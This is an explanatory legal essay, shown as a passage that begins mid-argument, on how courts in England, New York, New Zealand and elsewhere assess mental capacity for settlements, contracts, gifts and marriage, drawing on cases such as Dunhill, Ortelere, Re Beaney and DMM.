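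The trial judge asked whether Dunhill could understand the claim her lawyers had brought, in which the hardest decision was whether to take £12,500. He was not satisfied that she lacked the capacity to make that decision. But everyone accepted that she could not have conducted the larger and more complicated claim her lawyers should have brought. The Court of Appeal thought the larger claim was the relevant one. Lord Justice Ward said Dunhill had no idea the settlement would cost her "a minor fortune".

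The UK Supreme Court agreed. Otherwise, Lady Hale said, a claimant who would lack capacity with good advice could have it with bad advice, because the bad advice would leave her with less to decide. This is an important limit on the idea that a person needs only to understand a transaction when someone explains it, because the explanation has to be of the right transaction.

Burgin then argued that the settlement was an ordinary contract, which bound Dunhill because neither he nor his advisers knew or ought to have known of her incapacity. He lost on this too. Under the rules of court, a settlement by a person who lacks the capacity to conduct the claim is invalid without the court's approval, and the rules make no exception for an opponent who did not know. A judge had seen the agreed order in 2003, but only as a courtesy, and had not examined whether the sum was reasonable. Courts can uphold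 an honest settlement made without obvious disadvantage, but here the disadvantage was enormous, and the Supreme Court thought it would be unjust to uphold the agreement.

Burgin's side reasonably complained that the claimant's lawyers had made the mistake, and that she could sue them for negligence instead of reopening a case he thought had ended years before. Her counsel replied that a court would discount negligence damages to reflect the chance that she might have lost the original claim, and could not order regular payments for her care. The more basic reason for the rule is that it protects people from their own lawyers' mistakes as well as from themselves. A judge's approval lets an honest defendant make a settlement secure, but only if someone recognises the incapacity in time. Requiring that approval for everyday contracts, such as buying a car, would be absurd.

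### A teacher's pension

Unlike the people in these cases, who could not understand their transactions, Grace Ortelere understood hers very well. In *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide whether her mental illness could still invalidate the choice she made about her pension.

Ortelere had taught in New York City schools since 1924. In March 1964 she had what the court called a nervous breakdown, and a psychiatrist diagnosed psychosis with severe depression. Her husband gave up his job as an electrician, which paid $222 a week, to look after her. Some years earlier she had chosen a pension that would pay him whatever remained of her retirement reserve if she died before using it up. On 11 February 1965 she changed to the maximum pension, which paid her $450 a month instead of $375 but paid nothing after her death. She died less than two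 months later, at 60, and her husband lost the benefit of a reserve of $62,165.

Three days before making the choice, she wrote to the retirement board with eight precise questions. She asked, for example, how a particular option would affect her allowance if the beneficiary was a woman 27 years younger. The board's full written reply came after the choice had become irrevocable, but its chief clerk testified that he had answered the questions in person.

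Under New York's traditional test, a person lacked capacity to contract only if she was "wholly and absolutely incompetent to comprehend and understand" the transaction. Ortelere plainly was not, but her psychiatrist said she could not make a decision of any kind, and that patients with her illness might not know whether to get out of bed or how to make toast. Judge Breitel, writing for four of the six judges, thought the old test rested on the nineteenth-century psychological theory that mental illness affected all the faculties at once. A person might understand a choice perfectly and still be unable to control how she acted. He added that courts had often avoided the old test by finding a bargain unfair.

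The court ordered a new trial under a broader test. The illness had to be a medically classified psychosis, because otherwise few contracts would be safe from "some kind of psychological attack". The other party also had to know of the illness or have reason to know. Breitel thought the retirement system met this requirement, because Ortelere had been on medical leave and the Board of Education had involved its own psychiatrists. This is one of the weaker parts of his opinion, since a doctor who examined her for the Board nine days before she chose her pension thought she seemed recovered and rational.

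Judge Jasen, joined by one colleague, dissented. He did not see how someone could write such a letter and be unable to understand the answers. He also found the choice sensible, because the couple needed an income for two, an extra $75 a month was a 20% increase, and nothing suggested that she expected to die soon. He accepted that clear rules would sometimes cause injustice in borderline cases, but thought the new test would lead to frivolous claims and leave people unable to rely on contracts with those who appeared rational.

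Jasen was right that the choice was not obviously mad, but it was a large gamble for a couple with a house, $8,000 in savings and some farmland worth $5,000, because the husband had no job and the pension would stop when his wife died. Breitel said a court might conclude that the choice was so foolish that only psychosis could explain it. That comes close to the outcome approach, although the court also had evidence from a psychiatrist who had treated her for months.

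### Section 15 of the Restatement

Breitel relied on a draft of what became section 15 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements as summaries of the law, which courts may follow but do not have to. Under section 15, a contract is voidable if mental illness or defect leaves a person in either of two positions:

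- she is unable to understand the nature and consequences of the transaction in a reasonable manner; or
- she is unable to act in a reasonable manner in relation to it, and the other party has reason to know of her condition.

If the terms were fair and the other party did not know of her condition, she loses the right to avoid the contract to the extent that past performance or changed circumstances would make undoing it unjust. The court can then grant whatever relief justice requires.

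The first position does not require the other party to know of the incapacity, so the section gives more protection than *Hart* to someone who cannot understand the contract. Under the section, the seller in *Archer* could have avoided her sale because she was incapable and the price was too low to be fair. Hart would have had to show that O'Connor's terms were fair, which the New Zealand courts had denied, and that it was too late to undo the sale justly.

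Knowledge matters in the second position because this kind of incapacity is harder to detect. If a clerk had asked Ortelere to explain her options, she could probably have done so very well. The "use or weigh" requirement in the Mental Capacity Act deals with a similar problem, as does the ruling on George Key's will.

### From groceries to guarantees

Lord Justice Peter Gibson, whom the High Court quoted in *Baker v Hewston*, said that courts must consider capacity in relation to the transaction's "nature and complexity". The test in *Gibbons* allows for this without a separate standard for each kind of contract. A person must always be able to understand the general nature of what she is doing, but some contracts involve much more to understand.

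Someone buying groceries needs to understand that she is paying money and will get the food. If she is selling her house, she needs to understand that someone else will own it, that she will have to leave, and what she will receive for it. A guarantee can be harder still to understand, even if it is only a page long. She has to understand that she may have to pay another person's debt, perhaps years later or by selling her home, even if she never receives any of the money. California has a similar rule for complex documents.

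The required degree of understanding may stay the same from a grocery purchase to a house sale, but the person selling a house must be able to understand more facts and consequences further in the future. It would therefore be misleading to say that a house sale always requires a sharper mind than a grocery purchase.

According to Griffin Law, an English law firm, the High Court has confirmed that the *Gibbons* test is correct and that a person does not have to understand every detail. If she needs advice, she must be able to recognise that she needs it, find and instruct a suitable adviser, and make decisions based on the advice. Someone with a poor memory may therefore be able to sell a house through a solicitor. *Dunhill* shows the danger of relying too heavily on advice, since an adviser can make a decision look simple by leaving out most of what is at stake.

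Capacity matters less for contracts at the bottom of the range. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person who lacks the capacity to contract for necessary goods or services must still pay a reasonable price for them. A shopkeeper can sell food to a customer with advanced dementia and expect payment, but he cannot use the rule to enforce an excessive price. A lender who knowingly takes a guarantee from someone who cannot understand it has no such protection.

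### Does bargaining require more ability than giving?

Judge Glen took it as settled in *Khazaneh* that contracts require more capacity than wills. A common explanation is that people making contracts must be able to protect themselves against someone with opposing interests, while a testator, at least in theory, has no opposing party.

This is partly right. The seller in *Archer* opened with a price far below what her land was worth, and a less scrupulous buyer would have accepted it at once. But the *Gibbons* test does not measure the ability to bargain. Someone who understands that she is selling her house, and for how much, has capacity even if she negotiates very badly, as many people with healthy minds do.

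Many contracts also involve no bargaining. A supermarket customer pays the marked price, and Ortelere chose from a list of options offered by a public pension system whose purpose was to protect teachers and their families. Breitel treated the lack of an ordinary commercial opponent as a reason to make her choice easier to undo. The Gibbons sisters exchanged equal shares with each other. The claimant in *Dunhill* did have a real opponent, but it was her own lawyers who failed her, by asking for far too little.

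Under English law, a higher threshold also offers little protection against the other party to a contract. If he does not know that a person lacks capacity, the contract binds her even if she falls well below the threshold. If he does know, she can escape the contract under the knowledge rule, and if he exploits her weakness, courts can intervene even if she has capacity. The risk of a hard bargain is therefore a better reason to restrict what the stronger party may do than to require more understanding from the weaker one.

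This also complicates any ranking of wills and contracts. A will is void if the testator lacked capacity, however honest the people who inherit under it, but a seller who lacks capacity usually has to go through with the sale if the buyer was honest. A contract can therefore be harder to undo than a will, even if contracts have the higher threshold.

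## Gifts: Re Beaney (1978) and the size of the gift

The recipient of a gift has paid nothing for it, so a court has less reason to protect her than to protect an honest buyer. A gift can fail because the donor lacked capacity, even if the recipient did not know. How much the donor must be able to understand depends mainly on how much of her property she is giving away.

That rule comes from *Re Beaney*, which Martin Nourse QC decided in October 1977, according to ICLR's *In re Beaney, decd*. Mrs Beaney had three children, and her house was her only asset of any value. She was in hospital, and her mind had been failing for three years, when she signed a transfer of the house to her elder daughter. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Mackay v Blair* (2026) adds that a solicitor had told her the transfer would give her daughter the house. The witnesses thought she knew what she was doing.

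But the medical evidence, as the High Court recounted in *Kicks v Leigh*, was that her dementia was so advanced that she could not have had a lucid interval, and that she could not understand even that she was giving the house away outright. Nourse held the transfer void. According to a case summary, *In Re Beaney deceased*, she needed to understand that she was giving up her only valuable asset, pre-empting her will, and preferring one child while cutting out the other two.

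### The sliding scale

Nourse said that a will always requires a high degree of understanding, but the degree required for a gift varies. If the gift is trivial compared with the donor's other assets, a low degree is enough. If it disposes of her only valuable asset, she needs as much understanding as she would to make a will. She must then be able to understand the claims of everyone she might have given it to, and the extent of the property.

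The comparison with wills makes sense because a gift of nearly everything a person owns has much the same effect as a will. Once Mrs Beaney had given away her house, it hardly mattered what her will said. If the transfer had required less capacity than a will, a person who could no longer make a valid will could have achieved the same result by signing a different document.

Much of what changes along Nourse's scale is what the giver has to understand, although he spoke of the degree of understanding. A woman who gives her grandson £20 needs to understand that the money is now his. If she gives him her house, she also needs to be able to understand what else she owns and who else might have expected a share. The size of a gift is also relative to the giver's wealth. A gift of £5,000 is trivial for someone with £1 million and nearly everything for someone with £6,000.

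Hong Kong courts use the same scale, according to CLIC's *Dispositions inter vivos*, a guide to Hong Kong law. In England, the judge in *Kicks* chose Nourse's test over the one in the Mental Capacity Act. He thought the Act was meant for decisions about living people that come before the Court of Protection, not for disputes about gifts already made.

### Joyce Smith's house money

The gift made by Joyce Smith, the grandmother in *Kicks*, was near the top of the scale, because the £292,899.92 from the sale of her house was probably most of what she owned. The judge, Stephen Morris QC, held that she had to be capable of understanding the claims of all the people she might have benefited and the extent of what she was giving away. She also had to be able to understand how the gift would affect her own life, because she had moved into a care home and might need the money to pay for it.

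The court had little evidence about her mental state when she made the gift in April 2010. The previous November she had scored 23 out of 30 on the Mini Mental State Examination, which her GP took to show very mild impairment, but she had done badly on a test of short-term memory. Hospital doctors suspected that poor blood supply was affecting her thinking, but nobody told the court how severe this was or how it might affect a decision about money. A solicitor who visited her that month to discuss a power of attorney had no concerns about her capacity.

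Her grandchildren had permission to call an expert in old-age psychiatry. They did not call one, because they expected to win on undue influence and did not want to waste money on a report. Morris said that without an expert it would be speculation to conclude that she had declined by April, and their claim that she lacked capacity failed.

There was also no evidence that she had actually understood the gift. The only record of her speaking to the conveyancing solicitors was a brief note of one telephone call, in which she confirmed where the money should go. Morris treated this lack of evidence as irrelevant to capacity, which depended on what she could have understood.

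It was highly relevant to undue influence. On Christmas Eve 2009 she had told her GP that she wanted to stay in her home in Oxford. Three days later her daughter and son-in-law took her to Kent, and he changed the locks on her house. Within weeks she was in a care home, where her daughter told the staff to keep other relatives away. She had no independent advice about the gift, and that summer she told visitors that she did not know where her money was.

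Morris found that the mother had trusted and depended on her daughter, and that so large a gift called for an explanation. He therefore presumed undue influence. To rebut the presumption, the daughter had to show that her mother had made the gift freely and after "full, free and informed thought". The court had barred the daughter from presenting evidence after she repeatedly ignored its orders, so she could not do this. Morris set the gift aside and ordered the daughter to repay the whole sum with interest.

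A higher threshold for capacity would probably not have helped Joyce Smith. As far as the court could tell, her mind was good enough, but the people around her controlled whom she saw and arranged the sale themselves. To assess capacity, a court considers whether the donor could have understood a full explanation, which nobody seems to have given her. To assess undue influence, it considers what she actually knew and how free she was to refuse. A legal system that relied on capacity alone would have left the daughter with the money. The grandchildren would also have found it much harder to challenge a will, because they would have had to prove coercion.

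### Who has to prove what

In *Gorjat v Gorjat* (2010), the adult children of a man with dementia challenged his transfer of very large sums to a joint account with his second wife. The judge, Sarah Asplin QC, put the burden of proof on the children, but if they produced enough evidence to suggest that he lacked capacity, his wife would have to answer it.

Asplin accepted that the children had to raise a doubt about his ability to make this particular transfer, and that evidence of a generally failing mind was not enough, although evidence from before and after the transfer could be relevant. She thought it borderline whether they had done so. Even if they had, his wife had proved that he had capacity, partly through the evidence of a GP and a lawyer who had dealt with him and had no stake in the outcome.

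In legal terms, the legal burden stays on the challenger, while the evidential burden, the need to produce an answer, can move to the recipient. So in principle, evenly balanced evidence would defeat a will but not a gift. That difference is hard to defend when the donor gave away everything they owned, and Nourse himself reasoned that such a gift should be no easier to make than a will. In practice the difference may be small, because judges in gift cases also tend to ask whether the recipient has dispelled the doubt.

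### Roland's £200,000

Many disputed gifts are larger than a birthday present but smaller than a whole estate. *Corinne Blythe v Stephanie Blythe* (High Court of Justice, 2023) concerned £200,000 that Roland Blythe gave his daughter Corinne in September 2015 so that she could buy her council home at a discount. His will divided his estate equally between Corinne, her sister Stephanie and their brother. After his death Stephanie, his executor, argued that he had lacked capacity to make the gift, or that Corinne had unduly influenced him.

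A psychiatrist had diagnosed Roland with moderate dementia in 2013, when he scored 16 on the Mini Mental State Examination. With medication his score rose to 21 and then 23, and the memory clinic discharged him in May 2014. But when he returned in December 2015, two months after the gift, the psychiatrist found him badly disoriented, with signs of advanced dementia.

Stephanie said he had given away most of his assets. Master McQuail, the judge, calculated that the gift was about 45% of everything he owned, or roughly two thirds of his money if she left out his share of the house he lived in. She used the first figure and concluded that he had needed less understanding than a will would have required. The gift made his children's shares unequal, but it did not leave the other two with nothing, and he could also have favoured Corinne by changing his will.

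Which figure to use is debatable. For Stephanie and her brother, the share of the house was part of their inheritance and belonged in the total. But Roland could not easily have spent that share on his own care while he was living in the house. McQuail dealt with this by finding that Roland did not need the £200,000. The money had apparently been tied up in an investment for two years, and on the day of the gift he put another £45,000 into a savings account "for safe keeping".

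She upheld the gift. A friend who surveyed properties had inspected the home with Roland and reported to him on its condition, which suggested that Roland had thought about the purchase. Corinne said that he then arranged the transfer in a private meeting with a bank official. Her word deserved some caution because she had the money, but Stephanie had not called the official as a witness or produced the bank statements that might have supported her case. Stephanie also damaged her claim of undue influence by insisting that her father had never trusted Corinne.

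### A gift of the wrong house

Jeanne MacDougall appears to have given away a smaller part of her wealth than Roland did, but her gift failed. The High Court of Justice's *Gary Alexander MacDougall v Lloyd Philip Thomas & Ors* (2026) describes how, in April 2015, she gave her daughter Sandra and son-in-law Philip one of her four rental properties, which was worth £1.25 million. She had been living with the couple for years, and doctors had diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease in 2012. Her son Gary challenged the gift after she died.

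Two months before Jeanne signed the transfer, a psychiatrist assessed her and found that she had capacity. She told him that she wanted to give away her former home because she no longer needed it, but the transfer was for a different property. Sandra or Philip then told him the correct house number, and he assumed that she had merely confused 21 with 22. The solicitor noticed the problem, but he asked the psychiatrist to amend the report rather than see Jeanne again.

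Nicola Rushton KC, the judge, decided that the gift required a "fairly high" degree of understanding, though not as high as a will would. Jeanne had to be able to consider her overall finances, whether she might need the property or its rent in future, and the claims of other people, especially Gary. One expert witness had said that whether she had capacity could depend on the degree of understanding required. Based on the medical records, he thought she could have understood that she was giving away a property, but doubted that she could have weighed the gift against her own needs and what her children had already received.

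Rushton found that Jeanne could not make any real assessment of her financial needs, and held that she lacked capacity. Rushton also found undue influence, partly because the solicitor was too close to Philip to give Jeanne independent advice and because the gift created a large tax bill that Jeanne had no obvious means of paying. Unlike Nourse, Rushton treated a gift made without capacity as voidable, not void. Both sides had agreed on this, so she heard no argument that such a gift was void.

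*MacDougall* and *Blythe* suggest that the fraction of the donor's wealth given away is only a starting point. Roland still had some savings and a home he owned with his partner, and McQuail saw no sign that he would miss the money. Jeanne was richer, but she was likely to need expensive care, and she did not know which property she was giving up.

### Mrs MacKay and the Kaiapoi house

The latest appeal court decision on Nourse's scale is *Mackay v Blair*, from March 2026. Mrs MacKay had left school at 14 without learning to read and write properly, and her husband had managed her money until he died in April 2017. That November, still grieving, she paid $336,000, about a third of her assets, towards a house her daughter Ms Blair was buying in Kaiapoi, near Christchurch. She moved in part-time with her daughter and grandchildren, but the house was in Ms Blair's name alone. Mother and daughter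 fell out in 2019, and Mrs MacKay wanted her money back.

Mrs MacKay had signed a letter calling the payment a gift. Ms Blair had prepared it, using wording from a mortgage broker that was meant to satisfy the bank. A GP had certified that Mrs MacKay was of sound mind, and a solicitor had advised her to get independent legal advice, but she declined. A later psychological assessment put her reading age at seven and found a previously undiagnosed intellectual disability.

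The trial judge placed the gift between the two ends of Nourse's scale, closer to the top. He upheld the gift because he found that Mrs MacKay could tell a gift from a loan, knew she would not own any of the house, and understood how the payment affected her other children.

The Court of Appeal of New Zealand thought he had asked about too small a part of the arrangement. Mrs MacKay wanted to give her daughter money, but she also expected to live in the house and be looked after there for the rest of her life. There was no evidence that she understood that, if they fell out, she would have no right to stay, to get a refund or to receive care. The court held that this raised enough doubt to require Ms Blair to prove that her mother had capacity. It also said the trial judge should have considered the findings about Mrs MacKay's disability that both sides' psychiatrists accepted.

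This is a useful correction, because even someone who understands the word "gift" may not understand what she is risking. It resembles the Australian court's approach to the Gibbons sisters, who had to understand the plan behind their mortgages as well as the documents. But the New Zealand judges relied heavily on the fact that nobody had discussed these risks with Mrs MacKay, which is evidence that she did not understand them but not that she was unable to. One psychiatrist thought she would have struggled even with independent advice, but the other thought she probably had capacity.

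The court allowed the appeal and sent the case back to the High Court for a rehearing without deciding between them, so Mrs MacKay's capacity remained unresolved. The High Court would also have to consider whether she had kept a share in the house because she had helped to pay for it. That claim might succeed even if she had capacity, since it depends on whether she meant to make an outright gift.

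### Twelve small gifts

If courts looked at each payment separately, people could easily avoid a scale based on the size of a gift by splitting a large gift into smaller ones. Anyone assessing capacity therefore has to treat a series of gifts over a short period as a whole.

Suppose a woman rents her home and her only asset of value is £24,000 in savings. She gives a neighbour £2,000 a week for twelve weeks, which empties the account. Taken together, the payments give away her only valuable asset, so they require as much understanding as a will. Taken separately, each payment might seem to require only a low degree of understanding, because it is about 8% of what she started with. But the eleventh payment is half of what she has left at that point, and the twelfth is all of it.

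Her memory matters here in a way it would not for a single gift. She may understand each week that she is giving her neighbour £2,000, but not remember doing the same the week before. By the sixth payment, she needs to be able to understand that she has already given away £10,000 and that at this rate the rest will last seven weeks. If she can follow this when someone shows her a bank statement, she may still have capacity despite her poor memory.

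It is less clear what should happen to the first payment if she had no plan to make the others. Setting it aside because of what she did three months later seems harsh, particularly if her condition got worse in between. The case for treating the payments as one gift is strongest when they were part of a plan from the start, whether hers or the neighbour's.

In a 2010 English case that Rushton discussed in *MacDougall*, a dying woman signed a set of documents as part of a scheme to save tax by giving away almost all her property during her lifetime. Everyone accepted that she had needed a high degree of understanding when she gave instructions for the scheme as a whole. She no longer had that understanding when she signed, two days before her death, but the judge upheld the gifts by applying the rule for wills from *Parker v Felgate*.

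### The donor's own future

American law is more explicit about the donor's own needs. Section 8.1 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Property: Wills and Other Donative Transfers* sets the same standard for wills and for gifts the donor can take back. She must be able to understand, in a general way, what she owns, who would naturally expect to benefit and what she is doing with the property, and to form an orderly wish on that basis. For a gift she cannot take back, she must also be able to understand how it may affect her future financial security and that of anyone who depends on her.

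Read literally, the Restatement section requires more understanding for a birthday cheque than for a will, since the donor cannot take the money back once her grandson has cashed the cheque. A dispute over such a gift is unlikely to reach court, but Nourse's scale is more sensible for small gifts. The Restatement is better for large ones. Nourse required the donor of an only asset to understand as much as a testator, but the donor, unlike a testator, also has to consider how she will live without the property.

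English judges have since added this to Nourse's list, as Morris did in Joyce Smith's case and Rushton did in Jeanne MacDougall's. American fundraisers receive similar advice. Cal State LA's guidance recommends that advisers ask donors open-ended questions about how a gift will affect their finances.

Jeanne's case shows why the same gift may need more understanding in life than by will. Her 2011 will, which Rushton upheld, already left the rental property to Sandra and Philip, who argued that the gift merely gave them their inheritance early. But under the will, Jeanne would have kept the property and its rent until she died. A year after the gift, she moved into a care home, where she spent her last four years. Her dementia was worse in 2015 than in 2011, so the comparison is not perfect, but Rushton's point about future care would have applied to a healthier woman too.

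A large gift can also be much quicker to make than a will, and the donor cannot simply revoke it. Joyce Smith's money left her control after a short telephone call.

But there are good reasons not to set the threshold too high. Corinne needed £200,000 while she could still buy her home at a discount, and a legacy might have come too late. Some people would rather see their children benefit than leave them money, even if it means living on less themselves, and the law lets people make unwise decisions. Someone who falls below the threshold also loses much of her ability to make gifts, since a person acting for her under a power of attorney can usually make only modest ones without the Court of Protection's permission.

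The best argument for a higher threshold therefore supports only one extra requirement, that a donor be able to understand how she will manage without what she gives away. That understanding matters a great deal if she is giving away her only savings, but hardly at all if she is writing a birthday cheque. The argument does not justify requiring her to be better than a testator at weighing her children's claims.

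## Marriage: the case of DMM (2017)

Jeanne MacDougall could validly give away a house only if she could weigh the gift against her own future needs. Marriage can redirect far more property. In England it normally cancels an existing will, and if the person dies without making another, the new spouse takes a large share of the estate. Yet judges have long required people to understand very little in order to marry, and almost nothing about money. In 2017 a judge had to decide whether a man with Alzheimer's disease needed to understand at least that marriage would cancel his will.

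### A simple contract

The low threshold comes from *Durham v Durham* (1885), in which the judge called marriage a very simple contract that "does not require a high degree of intelligence to comprehend". Clough and Larsen, in *The (Not So) Simple Contract*, a paper from a Vancouver law firm, describe the case as an odd source for a general rule. The Earl of Durham sought an annulment, arguing that his wife must have been insane on their wedding day because she was cold to him and walked on the grass beside the paths to keep her distance. The judge decided that she had been shy and unhappy. He also thought marriage meant protection by the husband and submission by the wife, so his account of what made it simple is now outdated.

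Mr Justice Munby restated the test in *Sheffield City Council v E* (2004). E was 21 and allegedly functioned at the level of a 13-year-old. She wanted to marry S, a 37-year-old man with a substantial history of sexually violent crimes, and the council wanted to stop her. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Sheffield City Council v E*, the council asked for experts to assess her capacity to marry S specifically.

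Munby refused. E had to be able to understand what kind of contract marriage is and what spouses normally owe each other. He summarised this as an agreement to live together and love one another to the exclusion of all others, typically sharing a home and giving each other company, comfort and help. She did not have to be able to judge what sort of man S was. Munby said the contract would be the same whether she married "a loving pauper" or "a wife-beating millionaire". He did not decide whether E could marry, because he was only settling which questions the experts should answer.

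Munby thought marriage was unlike medical treatment because treatments vary and people usually need expert advice about them. Mr Justice Trowell followed *Sheffield* in *Stockport MBC v EKK* (2025), discussed in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity to marry*. He added that if a woman had to be able to assess her fiancé, a court would first have to decide which facts about him mattered, and courts don't do that for other brides.

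Judges, including Judge Marston in DMM's case, also worry about excluding people with impaired capacity from marriage. In *A Local Authority v AC & Ors (Consent to Marriage)*, Hayden (2026) added that marriage is the only way for many women in various cultures and religions to have children and a family.

These reasons are less persuasive because the law already interferes with such people's choices in other ways. The court in EKK's case assumed that she could not decide whom to see, so the people responsible for her could keep her fiancé away even if she had capacity to marry him. A judge can also make a forced marriage protection order to stop a wedding that someone with full capacity wants, if the danger to them is serious enough. Mental Capacity Law and Policy suggests that the case for a low, abstract threshold starts to look artificial when a person cannot make decisions about contact.

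A Canadian judge has come closer to what the Sheffield council wanted. In *Devore-Thompson v Poulain* (2017), which Clough and Larsen discuss, Justice Griffin of the British Columbia Supreme Court found that a woman with dementia had lacked capacity to marry, partly because she could not know what kind of person she was marrying.

### What marriage would do to the will

DMM was a retired insurance broker in his mid-80s. He had divorced many years earlier, had three adult daughters, and had lived for at least twenty years with SD, a woman in her 70s. In 2007 he gave one of his daughters, EJ, a power of attorney over his money.

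In November 2016 SD took DMM to have his capacity assessed by a psychiatrist, Dr Bailey, who concluded that he lacked the capacity to change his power of attorney but had the capacity to marry. DMM understood that he would be making an agreement and exchanging vows, and he was very clear that he had wanted to marry SD for many years. EJ lodged a formal objection at a register office and commissioned a report from an independent assessor, Mr Farmer. In June 2017 Farmer found that DMM lacked the capacity to marry or to make a will. DMM's GP questioned him the same month and thought he had the capacity to marry.

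The two doctors do not seem to have raised DMM's will. When Farmer did, DMM first said that marriage would mean leaving more to SD and less to his daughters. Farmer reminded him of his existing will, and DMM said he did not think it should change. After Farmer explained that marriage would affect it, DMM could not recall what the will provided or what his estate was worth.

He had made that will on 11 December 2013. It gave SD £300,000, two thirds of his pension and the right to live in his home for two years after his death, and it divided the rest among his daughters. He had about £125,000 in cash, pictures worth about £40,000 and a home worth £1.5 million to £1.6 million.

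If he married and died without a new will, SD would receive his personal possessions, the first £250,000 and half of the remainder. The Court of Protection put her total at about £950,000 to £990,000. Before tax, the daughters' combined share would fall from roughly £1.4 million to roughly £700,000.

### Certain and hypothetical consequences

Everyone accepted that the marriage would revoke the will. SD's barrister argued that DMM did not need to be able to understand this. She said that people of full capacity do not usually analyse their wills before they marry, so the requirement would set a higher test for DMM than for his bride.

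Marston disagreed. He held that the loss of the will was relevant information because it was a certain consequence of the marriage, and the Act requires only that a consequence be reasonably foreseeable. He contrasted it with a divorce settlement, which would depend on whether the marriage failed and what a court then ordered. He thought that requiring DMM to consider a settlement would set the standard too high and involve "too many hypothetical situations".

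Marston required only that DMM be able to understand that marrying would make his will invalid, so what he had wanted in December 2013 could no longer happen. DMM did not need to know how the intestacy rules would divide his estate. Marston had added one fact to what a person must be able to understand in order to marry, but left the required degree of understanding low. He had not made SD's character relevant either, since the will would become invalid whichever woman DMM married.

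The line is less clear than it looks. Revocation was certain, but the daughters would lose money only if SD outlived their father and he made no new will, and both conditions were hypothetical. It is also hard to see how someone could weigh the loss of a will if they knew only that it would be revoked and had no idea who would gain.

Marston sent the case for a fresh assessment and explained the result that October in a short second judgment, *DMM, Re (Alzheimer's : marriage : power of attorney)* (Marston, 2017). Dr Hugh Series, an old-age psychiatrist whom the parties had jointly instructed, had interviewed DMM for about two hours. DMM understood throughout that they were discussing the consequences of marrying SD. He knew that the marriage would cancel his will, that he might not be able to make another, and that his children might get less and SD more.

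Marston declared that DMM had capacity to marry. EJ alleged that SD had unduly influenced him and wanted Series to interview him again under stricter conditions, but Marston refused to order this. He also refused permission to appeal, though he delayed the declaration for a few days so that EJ could apply to the Court of Appeal. She did not apply, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re DMM*.

So the requirement did not stop the wedding, though it had looked likely to. This may be partly because Farmer had asked DMM to recall the terms of his will and the value of his estate, which the ruling did not require. But Farmer also reported that DMM could not retain what he was told for any length of time, and Series found that he could. DMM may have been better in September than in June, or Series may have explained things better, but the judgments do not settle which.

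### Whether the ruling asks too much

Marston's legal conclusion is more open to challenge than 39 Essex Chambers suggested in calling it seemingly "unimpeachable". The chambers did think it odd that DMM was not a party to the case when Marston decided what DMM had to understand.

A healthy groom who learns at the altar that marrying revokes his will can understand this at once. The objection that most brides and grooms have never heard of the rule therefore fails, even though the Law Commission thinks the public does not know it well, according to Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills*.

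The objection is stronger for someone with a very poor memory. Suppose a woman knows whom she loves and what marriage is, but forgets any fact about her will before she can weigh it. Under Marston's ruling she cannot marry at all. The Court of Protection could repair any harm the marriage did to her children by making a new will for her, but it could not consent to a marriage on her behalf. However, the court can make the will only if someone tells it about the wedding while she is still alive, which weakens the argument.

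Later judges have not taken up Marston's requirement. In 2019 Mr Justice Mostyn considered the case of a man with learning difficulties who wanted to marry the woman he lived with. Stowe Family Law (2019) reports that he had an estate of about £1.5 million, mostly from damages for the loss of his leg. He could not manage his property, but he had the capacity to make a will. His 2017 will left everything to his parents and said specifically that his fiancée should not benefit, and marriage would revoke that will too.

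Mostyn said that such a man needed to know, at most, that divorce might lead to a financial claim. He thought it "arguably dangerous" to require him to predict the size of the claim, because even lawyers cannot do so reliably. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mr Adrian Stuart Mundell v (Name 1)* reports that Mostyn also suggested a codicil, a formal amendment to the will, before any wedding, although he did not have to decide this point. Mondaq's *Preventing predatory marriage* explains that, under English law, a will remains valid after marriage if it says that it was made in anticipation of marrying a particular person. Only someone who still has testamentary capacity can use this solution, and Farmer thought DMM did not have it.

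Two years later Mostyn (2021), in *NB v MI*, went further. He held that financial consequences were not of the essence of marriage and that a person did not have to know about them. It was enough to be able to understand, in broad terms, that marriage gives a couple a recognised status and an expectation of each other's "society, comfort and assistance". His review of the cases on capacity to marry mentioned neither DMM nor wills.

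The woman in *NB v MI* had suffered a catastrophic brain injury in a car accident when she was six. She married in Pakistan in 2013 and later became estranged from her husband. She asked the English court to refuse to recognise the marriage or else annul it, arguing that she had lacked capacity on her wedding day. One expert thought she had understood the contract "at a very simple level" but could not think through its consequences, such as her husband's coming to live with her. Another, who thought she could marry, reported that she could describe marriage as a lifelong commitment involving compromise, and that she would not put up with a husband who was "nasty, controlling or unkind". Mostyn agreed with the second expert. Judges defend the low threshold because it allows people to marry, but in this case it worked against a woman who wanted to end her marriage.

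In EKK's case, Trowell gave examples of the reasonably foreseeable consequences of marriage, such as arranging a ceremony and considering where to live, but did not mention wills. It is hard to see why a person should have to understand that she may need to move house but not that her will is about to lapse, when only the lapse is certain.

The latest restatement came in July 2026. AC, a 20-year-old woman with a moderate learning disability, had gone through an Islamic marriage ceremony in Pakistan, and the police had charged her mother, her grandmother and a family friend with forcing her into it. Hayden accepted that the earlier cases contradict one another on key points and warned against a test that makes people with impairments consider things other couples never think about. AC had to be able to understand that two people were agreeing to join their lives and wanted others to recognise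 this, and that entering and leaving a marriage both require a formal process. Irwin Mitchell's *A Local Authority v AC (Consent to Marriage)* (2026), by AC's solicitor, calls this a new legal test.

Hayden's wording is simpler than Munby's, but he also required the capacity to engage in sexual relations, which Mostyn had held was not essential. Since the Supreme Court's decision in JB, that capacity has included understanding that the other person must consent throughout. A man who could not understand this could not marry, even if he and his fiancée wanted only companionship. Hayden reasoned that such a marriage could expose vulnerable people to abuse. He may be right, but his requirement raises the threshold for marriage more than anything Marston did.

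No appeal court has ruled on DMM's case. Mostyn and Hayden are High Court judges and outrank Marston, but neither said he was wrong. His ruling may still apply as a narrow rule for people who have already made a will.

### Separation and divorce

Canadian courts have ranked the decisions to enter and leave a marriage. In *Calvert v Calvert*, a 1997 Ontario case, the judge called separation the simplest act, because people only have to know whom they do or do not want to live with. Divorce required "a bit more understanding", including a wish to no longer be married. She added that if marriage was simple, divorce must be equally simple. She ranked financial matters and instructing a lawyer above these personal decisions, and noted that making a will had been placed highest.

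The court held that Marie Calvert had the capacity to separate and divorce, although she may have been unable to instruct a lawyer and, according to Canadian MoneySaver, forgot to put the bananas in her banana bread. It ordered her husband to pay her more than $6 million.

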